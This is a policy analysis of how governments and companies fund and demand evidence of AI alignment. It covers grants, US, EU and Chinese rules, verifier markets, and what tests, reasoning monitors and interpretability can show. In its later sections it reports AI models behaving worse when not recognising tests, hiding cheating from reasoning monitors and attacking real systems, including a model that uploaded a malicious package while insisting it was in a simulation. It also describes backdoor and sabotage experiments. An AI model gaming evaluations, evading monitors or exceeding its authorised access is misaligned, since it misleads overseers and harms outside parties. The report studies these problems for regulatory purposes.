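In *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published in February 2026, the UK government promised a second round that summer. The AI Security Institute later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer further academic grants. It does not appear to have announced a successor since.

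The AI Security Institute has had smaller schemes, which do not replace a fund for alignment. Its *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund offering up to £200,000 per project for work on AI security, and 20 projects on how society can withstand AI-related risks.

The institute itself is getting more money. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* linked growing concern about AI safety to security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models during tests. The Treasury did not specify a share for outside researchers, so it is unclear whether universities will benefit. This matters to researchers who might move into alignment from mathematics or economics, because a two-year grant with no clear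 successor is a weak basis for changing fields.

### How much governments and companies spend

Mint's *AI oversight* puts AISI's annual budget at about £66 million and calls the institute the world's best-funded agency for testing the most advanced models. The US centre, which reviews models for the Commerce Department, gets $10 million a year, about an eighth as much, according to an Associated Press story carried by América TeVé. The centre has had no permanent director since one was dismissed within days and a successor resigned after a few months. Canada set up its institute in 2024 with C$50 million over five years.

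Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compares the original £15 million with funding from two other sources. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the field, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight the year before. But Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency had already committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical assurances about AI systems. Safeguarded AI is therefore larger than the Alignment Project and more directly concerned with verification.

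Developers publish little about what they spend on alignment. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at less than 5% of staff at one large AI company, less than 1% at another, and in between at three more. This is consistent with Tegmark's rough guess that companies spend 1% of their budgets on safety, but staff numbers don't include computing power, which is a large part of the cost. Even a small share of a large company's budget could exceed everything the Alignment Project has awarded.

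### What a grant tells researchers

A grant shows that a government considers a question important, but not what answer a regulator would accept. AISI judged applications on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team. These criteria are sensible for choosing research, but they do not define sufficient evidence of alignment. AISI also does not license AI systems, so satisfying it does not bring any product closer to approval.

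Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, describe tests in which AISI placed models in simulated jobs at an AI company and looked for attempts to sabotage safety research. They concede that a model might attempt sabotage only when it was confident of not being caught. The report shows developers what sort of evidence AISI finds informative, but not how much would be enough.

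The FDA's experience suggests that this gap will not close on its own. Public money helped academics run good trials, but companies did not learn what the FDA would accept until the agency had to defend its decisions about old drugs. The £120 million for AISI, part of which is for technical standards, may be a more useful signal than the grants, because developers could at least use standards to decide what to measure, even if no law required them to.

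Grants are better at building expertise. Government agencies will need people who can judge a safety case and do not work for the company that wrote it. AISI's researchers help shape the projects and advise the grant recipients, so both groups learn from the work.

### Company money in a public fund

OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says its money does not influence how AISI selects projects and only lets more proposals that have already passed review go ahead. This is believable for the first round, because AISI had planned to make its decisions by November 2025 and OpenAI announced its grant the following February. But Anthropic and Amazon were backers from the beginning. The advisory board also includes Zico Kolter, a member of OpenAI's board, and Sydney Levine of Google DeepMind.

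Company funding is a bigger problem when it helps pay for a verdict on the company's own model, which outsiders have good reason to doubt, than when it helps pay for a new test. If the researchers publish the test, rivals and critics can try it themselves and should eventually expose a bad one. The Alignment Project mostly pays for methods, so it is less exposed to this objection than NIH was when it commissioned a study of experiments it had funded.

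A less obvious risk is that companies could influence which questions outside researchers study. OpenAI says that companies like itself are best placed to do research that requires the most advanced models and a lot of computing power, and that outsiders are valuable for theory and unconventional ideas. This accurately describes who has the equipment, but a research plan based on it would leave companies to gather the evidence about their own most capable systems, which is the evidence an outsider would want to check. Public money can make outside researchers less dependent on companies by paying for access to models, but free credits may make them more dependent. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, for instance, will cost the government £100 million and receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

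### Arbel's case for rewards

Yonathan Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, wants the United States to reward companies for safety. In *Catalytic Regulation* (2026), he points out that American politicians currently have little interest in mandates and that tax credits do not require anyone to vote to restrict American companies. He also thinks that governments do not yet know what a good mandate would require, and that rewards could help them find out.

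Arbel models his proposed tax credit for safety research on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged companies to develop treatments for rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. Arbel argues that drug companies already had money, and the Act's tax credit changed how they spent additional funds. He thinks AI companies also have the resources but need an incentive to direct them to safety. He cites OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to a safety team that he says got only 1% to 2%.

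The Act is a less helpful precedent than it looks. It also gave successful companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the tax credit was not solely responsible for the Act's success. More importantly, the subsidy directed companies towards a test that already existed. An orphan drug still had to satisfy the FDA, which by 1983 had spent more than a decade explaining what good evidence was.

Arbel acknowledges that safety benchmarks often track general ability, which makes it hard to distinguish the research a safety credit is meant to support from ordinary product development. He proposes audits, and adds that it would be irrational for companies to scheme to divert a modest subsidy because they already have every incentive to improve their models' abilities. But a company could collect the credit without diverting anything, by relabeling work it already planned to do, such as training a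 model to follow instructions more reliably.

Arbel's second idea is to give customers a credit of perhaps 10% of the price of AI services that earn a safety certificate. Foreign developers would have a reason to qualify too, as foreign appliance makers did when the United States subsidized efficient products. Officials can measure how much electricity a refrigerator uses, but no accepted test exists for resistance to deceptive alignment, which Arbel's certificate would cover. A deceptively aligned model behaves well only to hide its real aims. Arbel would begin with common-sense criteria and revise them once or twice a year. Those revisions would help, but until the criteria improved, developers would have reason to aim only for the certificate, just as power companies had reason to remove exactly 90% of their sulphur dioxide.

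Arbel also suggests favouring safer companies in government purchasing, and patents that would let the inventor of a safety method charge competitors a fair royalty. The patents would be worth much more if competitors were required to use the method, because otherwise they could avoid the royalty by not using it. He also proposes a presidential medal and a public leaderboard, arguing that prestige is hard to fake, though a leaderboard result is relatively easy to fake if a model can identify the test. He bases his claim that public recognition works partly on an American workplace scheme whose members have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but safe workplaces are presumably more likely to join.

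### Rewards compared with a mandate

A mandate gives companies a much larger incentive than a tax credit does. Suppose that a method for testing alignment would cost $100 million to develop and that a company's new model will earn $5 billion a year. A 25% tax credit lowers the cost to $75 million, but the company still loses that money if the method brings in no customers. If the company cannot sell the model without the method, a three-month delay costs it $1.25 billion in revenue, far more than the method would. Companies have responded to incentives in this way before. Upjohn left Panalba's claims unproven for 12 years, while the owners of Zion and Indian Point paid for good risk assessments when they might have lost their plants. The larger incentive also makes it more profitable to lobby against the rule or find a way around the test.

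Arbel's opening example supports both approaches. Volvo began fitting three-point belts to all its cars in 1959, nine years before American law required belts in new cars, so a company with a commercial reason to care about safety can invent something without a mandate. But Ford had offered belts as a $9 option in 1956 and gained no competitive edge, and by Arbel's account, wearing three-point belts became the norm only decades after Volvo introduced them.

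Rewards have an advantage when the method is far from ready, because they can pay for partial progress. California's electric-car rule gave carmakers little credit for a slightly better battery that was still not good enough for a car, while makers of phones and laptops paid for each improvement. A government could create a similar market for alignment by buying tools that detect some kinds of deception, without claiming that they detect all kinds. Britain's October package includes an additional £60 million for a scheme that buys research and development, including work on AI assurance, and a £15 million prize for AI that solves people's everyday problems, though the first award is for health.

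Companies rarely oppose such spending. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) says the trade association had asked for more money for AISI, and OpenAI has asked American politicians to give more to the US centre. This supports Arbel's view that rewards are easier to enact. Companies may also rarely object because neither measure could keep a product off the market.

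## What AI laws and proposals now require developers to show

In early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union had a law requiring developers to show that a frontier model was aligned before release. Several laws and proposals mention loss of control or misalignment, but none specifies what evidence about either would be sufficient. Governments mostly ask for a published safety plan, an audit of whether the company followed it, or time for officials to test for particular dangers such as skill at cyberattacks.

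### Disclosure

California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, as Tam explains in *United States*. A safety framework describes how a company looks for the worst risks and what it will do about them. Developers must also publish a report, usually called a system card, on each new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. The legislature first passed a version that banned the release of any model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban's removal.

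One part of California's law concerns alignment directly. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if the deception makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Officials may learn of dangerous behaviour they would otherwise have missed, but only if developers look for deception.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers that break those rules a year later. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks to the public and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Meta declined to sign it. Signatories agree to assess four risks: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale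 manipulation, and loss of control over the model. The code lists misalignment with human intent among the possible sources of risk.

Companies that sign the code also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model, explaining why its remaining risks are acceptable. This resembles a safety case, and it comes closer to a demand for evidence of alignment than anything in American law. But the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and does not have to wait for approval. The code calls for state-of-the-art testing, so a developer can comply by using the best available tests for loss of control, even if no available test can show that a model is aligned.

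### Audits of a company's own plan

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits, which Tam describes as audits of compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants Congress to require more. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* distinguishes between checking that a developer follows its safety framework and checking that the framework is adequate. A company could pass a compliance audit by running a published deception test as promised, even if its model could easily recognize the test. ARI argues that current state laws do not guarantee adequate frameworks, and it proposes that only the government judge whether a framework is adequate.

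The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of six technology companies signed on 29 September, also relies on compliance checks. The companies agreed to monitor "the capabilities and alignment of their models", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. An outside auditor is to assess whether the companies' controls work as intended. The Accord is unusual in naming alignment, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that it creates no new legal requirements. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* adds that companies can choose auditors without a government licence, though the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that broke its public promises. Two weeks before the signing, ARI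 (2026) and allied groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards written by the government rather than the companies.

The most developed federal bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It grew out of a June draft that relied on independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government would license to assess AI developers. These organizations would have conducted twice-yearly audits of every developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

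According to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, the FRONTIER Act holds developers and their verifiers to one public standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". This phrase is as open-ended as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" in the 1962 drug amendments, which the FDA took seven years to define. It is also harder to define because it describes a result rather than a kind of study that scientists already know how to do, as the drug phrase did.

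OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. AI companies also have a commercial reason to want one national rule, since it could override differing state rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for federal law, found that the company had explained how the law would override state law in far more detail than it had described the measurement methods and assessors the system would depend on.

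Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. She had published a summary but not the bill's text by late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*), but Trump could veto any bill they pass.

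### Government testing and the power to block a release

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing, according to MeriTalk. Officials shortened the period from 90 days in an earlier draft after industry objected, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026).

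The order covers models' abilities in cyberattacks, not their alignment. The National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the classified benchmark that determines which models qualify and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the NSA can catch its mistakes, and proposes that federally funded research centres check its work. Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for companies to train their models to pass, but it also prevents other researchers from learning from it.

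The government has already used other powers to keep models off the market. In June it directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over concerns that users could bypass their safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality, so on 12 June it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the main restrictions by the end of the month. The Cato Institute argues that the executive can do this without published criteria, public reasons or an appeal. Without criteria or reasons, companies cannot tell what evidence would satisfy the government, whereas drug companies in the 1960s could at least learn from the FDA's rejection letters what was missing.

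The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make government testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the NSA their models, along with information about training and safety tests, before release and after any substantial change. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deploying the model, but could deploy it without doing so if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk.

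Under the 1938 drug law, approval by default weakened the demand for good evidence. The new bill might work better, because the NSA would run tests itself instead of relying on what companies submit. That would build expertise inside the government, but it would give companies little reason to develop their own evidence. The bill also does not cover alignment.

Anthropic's draft federal bill covers loss of control but puts the burden of proof on the government. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that there was a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

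Most of these measures therefore allow a model onto the market unless someone in government acts.

| Measure | What could stop a release | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing in the order itself | The developer may release the model |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | The Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | The developer may release the model |
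| Anthropic's draft | A judge agrees that the model poses a severe, near-term risk | The developer may release the model |
| American AI Security Act | The developer has not carried out the NSA's recommendations | The developer may release the model after the deadline |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | The bill bans superintelligence and pauses other advanced development until a new agency exists | The pause continues |

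Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the last of these in September, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The proposal's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to keep operating when a human tries to shut the system down. To avoid the ban, a developer might therefore have to show that its system lacked this ability, which would create some demand for evidence related to alignment.

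Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since asked for more than his company's draft would require. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and limits on the pace of frontier development. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Such a threshold would put the burden of proof on the developer. It could become a proof-of-safety requirement for alignment if lawmakers included alignment among the thresholds and could specify how to measure it.

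China already requires a form of approval, but mainly for a property other than alignment. Companies there must pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. The rule took effect in August 2023, and a technical standard followed about half a year later. To meet the standard, a model must, among other things, refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. Officials could write the standard quickly because it concerns what a model says, such as politically forbidden content, which evaluators can check by reading the answers.

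### What the demand has produced

The laws have had little time to change how companies gather evidence, and so far they have mostly led to documents. Developers were publishing safety frameworks and system cards before any American law required them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares company policies from before California's law took effect, found that they included plans for when to test models and conditions for halting deployment. California's law makes such documents harder to abandon and easier to compare.

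Outside evaluators have gained better access. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October, six researchers from METR have had similar access to Anthropic's new models as employees do. An evaluator inside a company can see tests the company chose not to publish and how its staff responded to warnings, which a system card may leave out. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, also published investigations of a July breach in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

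No law required this access. In September, Anthropic offered to embed evaluators, after a summer in which several companies' models broke into outside computer systems. Embarrassment over these incidents and the prospect of a stricter law probably both contributed, which suggests that regulatory demand can influence companies before a legislature votes. But the companies can still withdraw access they granted voluntarily.

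An auditing industry has been slower to appear. ARI says no healthy market of independent verification organizations exists, and that it is unclear when or whether one will emerge. Gottheimer thinks outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Illinois will provide an early test of Anthony Aguirre's argument that evaluators are scarce because no law gives them customers. If he is right, auditing firms will probably start preparing well before the 2028 audits. However, Illinois could get enough firms to check paperwork without getting better at detecting misaligned models.

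### Competition among licensed verifiers

Some advocates expect a market to improve the methods as well as supply the auditors. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" for AI in 2019. In their scheme, the government sets the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate, and licenses private regulators that can achieve it. Every developer must hire one. A private regulator that finds a cheaper or less intrusive way to get the result will attract more clients, so it has a reason to invest in better methods. To keep regulators from competing through leniency, the government revokes the licence of any that fail to achieve the result.

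Dean Ball, who debated Max Tegmark on proof-of-safety rules, proposed a voluntary system of licensed verifiers in 2025. Developers that joined would be protected from some lawsuits, but would lose that protection if their verifier lost its licence, which would give them a reason to avoid lax verifiers. Fathom makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act, saying it would let verifiers "sharpen their methods" instead of requiring one kind of test by law.

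The government has to be able to tell a good verifier from a bad one, which is difficult. Fathom wants verifiers to be accountable for real-world outcomes, but catastrophes are rare. Suppose two verifiers each oversee 20 models for five years, or 100 model-years. Models that the careful verifier approves cause one disaster per 1,000 model-years, while those the careless one approves cause one per 100.

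| Verifier | Disasters per model-year | Chance of a clean record after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| Careless | 1 in 100 | 37% |

The careless verifier would still have a clean record more than a third of the time. Otherwise, the government would learn of the problem only after a disaster. If both rates were ten times lower, the chances of a clean record would be 99% and 90%, and the government could learn almost nothing from outcomes.

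The government could get faster feedback by testing verifiers with the planted-deception exercise in *Affirmative safety* and licensing only those that passed. Verifiers would then have a reason to compete on how well they detect deception. The exercise has limits, but using it this way would be better than auditing paperwork.

ARI would have the government do all the examinations at first. If enough competent verifiers appeared, two of them would eventually examine each developer for each type of risk. The developer would choose one and the government would assign the other. Any marked difference between their findings would prompt a review. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from a single developer. Government examiners would keep doing some examinations so that they could judge the verifiers' performance.

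These rules are a good defence against verifiers that go easy on their clients. They help less when verifiers don't know how to detect a misaligned model, because two honest examiners will then agree that nothing is wrong. Regulatory markets will probably work best once there is a basic way to measure alignment. Suppliers of catalytic converters, for example, could compete because everyone could measure exhaust. Until alignment can be measured, a verifier that spent heavily on research might lose clients to one that charged less for an equally acceptable certificate.

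A verifier with a good test still needs someone to act on the result. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, said that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She also co-wrote a paper warning that companies could capture the system and use it to keep out competitors.

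### Companies' own conditions for going ahead

A company can itself create demand for evidence by refusing to train or release a model until the model meets some condition. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. This is the clearest case so far of evidence about alignment stopping a product, and no regulator was involved. It supports Ball's view that companies will act on a useful test without a law. But a better result would not have shown that the model was aligned, for the reason David Krueger gave the Canadian committee.

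Anthropic has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. The company has also postponed the internal use of an advanced model and plans to move another 100 employees to alignment, security and safeguards, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. Advocates of a proof-of-safety rule hope it would make companies move staff in this way. Punto Informatico reported that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model before using the results to make future models more capable. Amodei's proposed law would require 60 to 90 days, which suggests that a company will accept a longer delay if its competitors must do the same.

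Other voluntary commitments are more general. In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that agreed to ten principles for responsible development after a meeting with King Charles, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Broad principles give companies less reason to gather evidence than specific conditions that could delay a product.

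OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) also proposes applying safety cases to training. This could help with dangers that some current bills miss. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, began during an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast therefore questioned whether it would apply to a similar incident.

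A safety case for training would have to show that a model would not cause serious harm while its developer was building and testing it. Part of that case could rest on containment measures, such as blocking internet access, which engineers can test without knowing the model's goals. The developer could get permission to continue training on that basis without showing that the model was aligned. Unless an outsider had to accept the safety case, the developer would be judging its own work while losing money with each week of delay.

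## What the evidence about alignment can and cannot show today

A developer required to show this year that its model is aligned could submit test results, the model's written reasoning, measurements of its internal computation, audits that check whether investigators can find deliberately planted faults, and mathematical proofs about some components. Researchers have become good at using these methods to find faults, and AI systems can now fix some faults with little human help. But no method can yet show that a highly capable model has no serious faults left.

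### What a clean test record assumes

In a behavioural test, evaluators put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. They might leave a password unguarded, or set a task that the model can finish only by breaking a rule. A bad result is strong evidence of a fault. Evaluators can also compare two versions of a model. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published stress tests of a method that trained OpenAI's o3 model to consult written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a restriction. The model took covert actions in 13% of test runs before this training and 0.4% after it.

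A clean result shows much less. By the 3/*n* rule used for failure-free driving, 3,000 clean tests would put the failure rate below about one in 1,000. This assumes that the tests fairly sample the situations the model will meet in use, and that the model acts the same whether or not it is being tested. Both assumptions are doubtful for a general-purpose AI system.

### The comparison with crash tests

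*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks, or standard sets of test cases, cannot validate the safety of AI the way crash tests and clinical trials validate the safety of cars and drugs. Crashes follow known physical laws, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them at 40. Drug researchers use pharmacology to choose trial patients who resemble future patients, for example in body weight, which affects the right dose. But a neural network learns whatever correlations help it during training, and because nobody knows which ones it has learned, nobody can infer from a passed test how it will handle the next case.

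Stanovsky and colleagues give the example of a talking toy that must refuse dangerous requests. In its safety test, the word "help" appears in every dangerous request and in none of the harmless ones. The toy could pass by refusing any request with that word, and then answer a child who says "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that a person should have to approve an AI system's decisions in high-risk uses, however well it scores, and that low-risk products should carry warning labels.

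The contrast with drugs is overdrawn, because a regulator can estimate the average failure rate of an opaque system from a fair sample of its use. A randomized trial can show that a drug works even if nobody knows how, because random assignment balances unknown influences between the groups. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone explained its main effect. Waymo's injury record is a closer example, since the company's cars rely on neural networks and researchers measured their crash rates without explaining what the networks had learned. Stanovsky and colleagues object that developers keep adjusting a model until it passes, which makes its score misleading. They say this has happened even with hidden benchmarks, though fresh, confidential tests reduce the problem.

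Crash tests also generalize less well than the argument suggests. In 2016 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group, tested seven small SUVs that had good ratings for a crash at the driver's front corner. Only one protected the passenger equally well in a crash on the other side. The passenger side was an obvious gap, so the engineers knew which test to add. But evaluators of a general-purpose AI system have no comparable list of what their tests leave out.

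So the argument does not show that testing is useless, but it does count against using benchmarks to rule out rare failures in unfamiliar conditions. Stanovsky and colleagues set alignment aside and discuss only malfunctions, but their argument is stronger for a system that changes its behavior when tested.

### Models that recognize tests

Suppose that a model misbehaves in one out of 100 opportunities, but never when it recognizes a test. Evaluators run 1,000 independent tests.

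| Share of tests the model recognizes | Tests it does not recognize | Chance that all 1,000 are clean |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 90% | 100 | 37% |
| 99% | 10 | 90% |
| All | 0 | 100% |

Suppose a model hides its misbehavior whenever it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, running ten times as many would almost certainly expose it, but if it recognizes all of them, no number would. Volkswagen's engineers had to program its cars to detect emissions tests, but a model can learn to detect tests during training without anyone intending it.

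The stress tests by Apollo and OpenAI showed that models were getting better at recognising tests. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Apollo's chief executive reported that the rate of evaluation awareness started at 1% to 2% and reached 20.6% in an experimental training run (Hobbhahn, 2025). Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py". Covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed this awareness and rarer when they added it. Some of the fall in covert misbehaviour to 0.4% may therefore reflect better detection of tests rather than better alignment.

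*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured more directly whether models can tell tests from real use. It asked 12 models which of 746 records came from tests and which from real use. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their own company's older models.

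These scores measure what models can do when asked. A model may not consider the question unprompted, and it may answer dishonestly. The scores also depend on the choice of examples. Every judge tended to classify conversations written by Claude models as real use, and this effect was large enough to change the ranking of the judges. One proposal for making tests more realistic is to have the model under test rewrite the last reply in a real conversation. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even after they replaced the last nine messages.

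How often models mention a test unprompted varies widely. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. But *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a study of models that exploit loopholes in their instructions, found such mentions extremely rare in its tests. The news site Forkast reported that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned an alignment test in 16% of Apollo's samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognized fewer tests, or mentioned fewer of those it recognized.

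Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models it was compared with. Like Gryphon's results for modified viruses, this finding is about relative risk, so it doesn't establish how dangerous any of the models is.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies a broader habit, in which a model reasons about how its developers are testing, training or grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) found more of this reasoning in later versions of o3, although those versions rarely both recognized a test of their preferences and then chose against the grader. OpenAI reported that late in training the reasoning could become so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in an alignment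 test. In *models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critic on the forum LessWrong disputes how Schoen and Nitishinskaya read their transcripts. If experts disagree about whether a model thinks it is being tested, a regulator has little basis for assuming that it does not.

### The failure that Anthropic's audits missed

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public library of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation.

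Mythos 5 apparently behaved badly because it treated the real world as a test. Anthropic suggests that training in simulated environments may bias models towards assuming they are in a test when they are uncertain. Evaluators usually worry about a different problem, that a model will behave well because it recognizes a test. In both cases, behaviour in tests is a poor guide to behaviour in use.

Anthropic's pre-release audits had not revealed signs of misalignment this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave conflicting signs of whether it was real or simulated. It had also trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them on exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not finish a task. The version trained without those exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation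 between training runs, and employees found that version more useful. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out the exercises a mistake.

After the incidents, Anthropic built a simulation of the scenario. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was simulated. Anthropic can be fairly confident that the newer models are an improvement, but it does not know how often they would cause harm in a real system.

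### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers have people or other models read it for signs of trouble. This can reveal an intention that is not obvious from the actions. Anthropic found, for example, that one of its monitors would probably have caught an incident involving an internal research model, but only because the model's written reasoning identified the harm.

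The same monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behavior. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can repeat the model's errors. In this case, the model's claims about a simulation led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless.

Written reasoning is also an incomplete record of what a model can recognize about its situation. Anthropic showed each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion after only about 1 in 100 of its actions. Anthropic first reported that the model attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, but later said it should not have made such a strong claim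 based only on what the model said.

A badly designed rule could make this evidence less reliable. In 2025 OpenAI researchers penalized a model for writing about its plans to cheat, and it learned to cheat without mentioning them. If a regulator judged models by how many suspicious sentences they wrote, developers would have a reason to train models not to write them. The evidence may weaken even without such pressure. In September 2026 OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was harder to monitor.

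### Examining internal computation

Interpretability researchers study the numbers a network computes. They can look for a pattern that is stronger when a model reads tests than when it reads ordinary conversations, then weaken that pattern and see whether the model behaves differently. If it does, they have evidence about what causes the behavior, and that evidence doesn't depend on the model's own account. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* cites Anthropic's use of this method on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model was in some cases more likely to misbehave when offered a tempting opportunity if its tendency to mention tests was suppressed, which means its ordinary test results had been somewhat too good.

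Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report that such methods can carry over from small models to larger ones. Researchers had planted a backdoor, a hidden trigger that sets off bad behaviour, in a model with half a billion parameters. They found a pattern that almost disabled the backdoor, and an adapted version cut the trigger's success rate from nearly 100% to under 5% in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Upadhyay and colleagues want to require AI companies to release small versions of their largest models so that outsiders can do such work. The proposal would widen access cheaply, but the backdoor experiment used models far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers knew what fault they were looking for.

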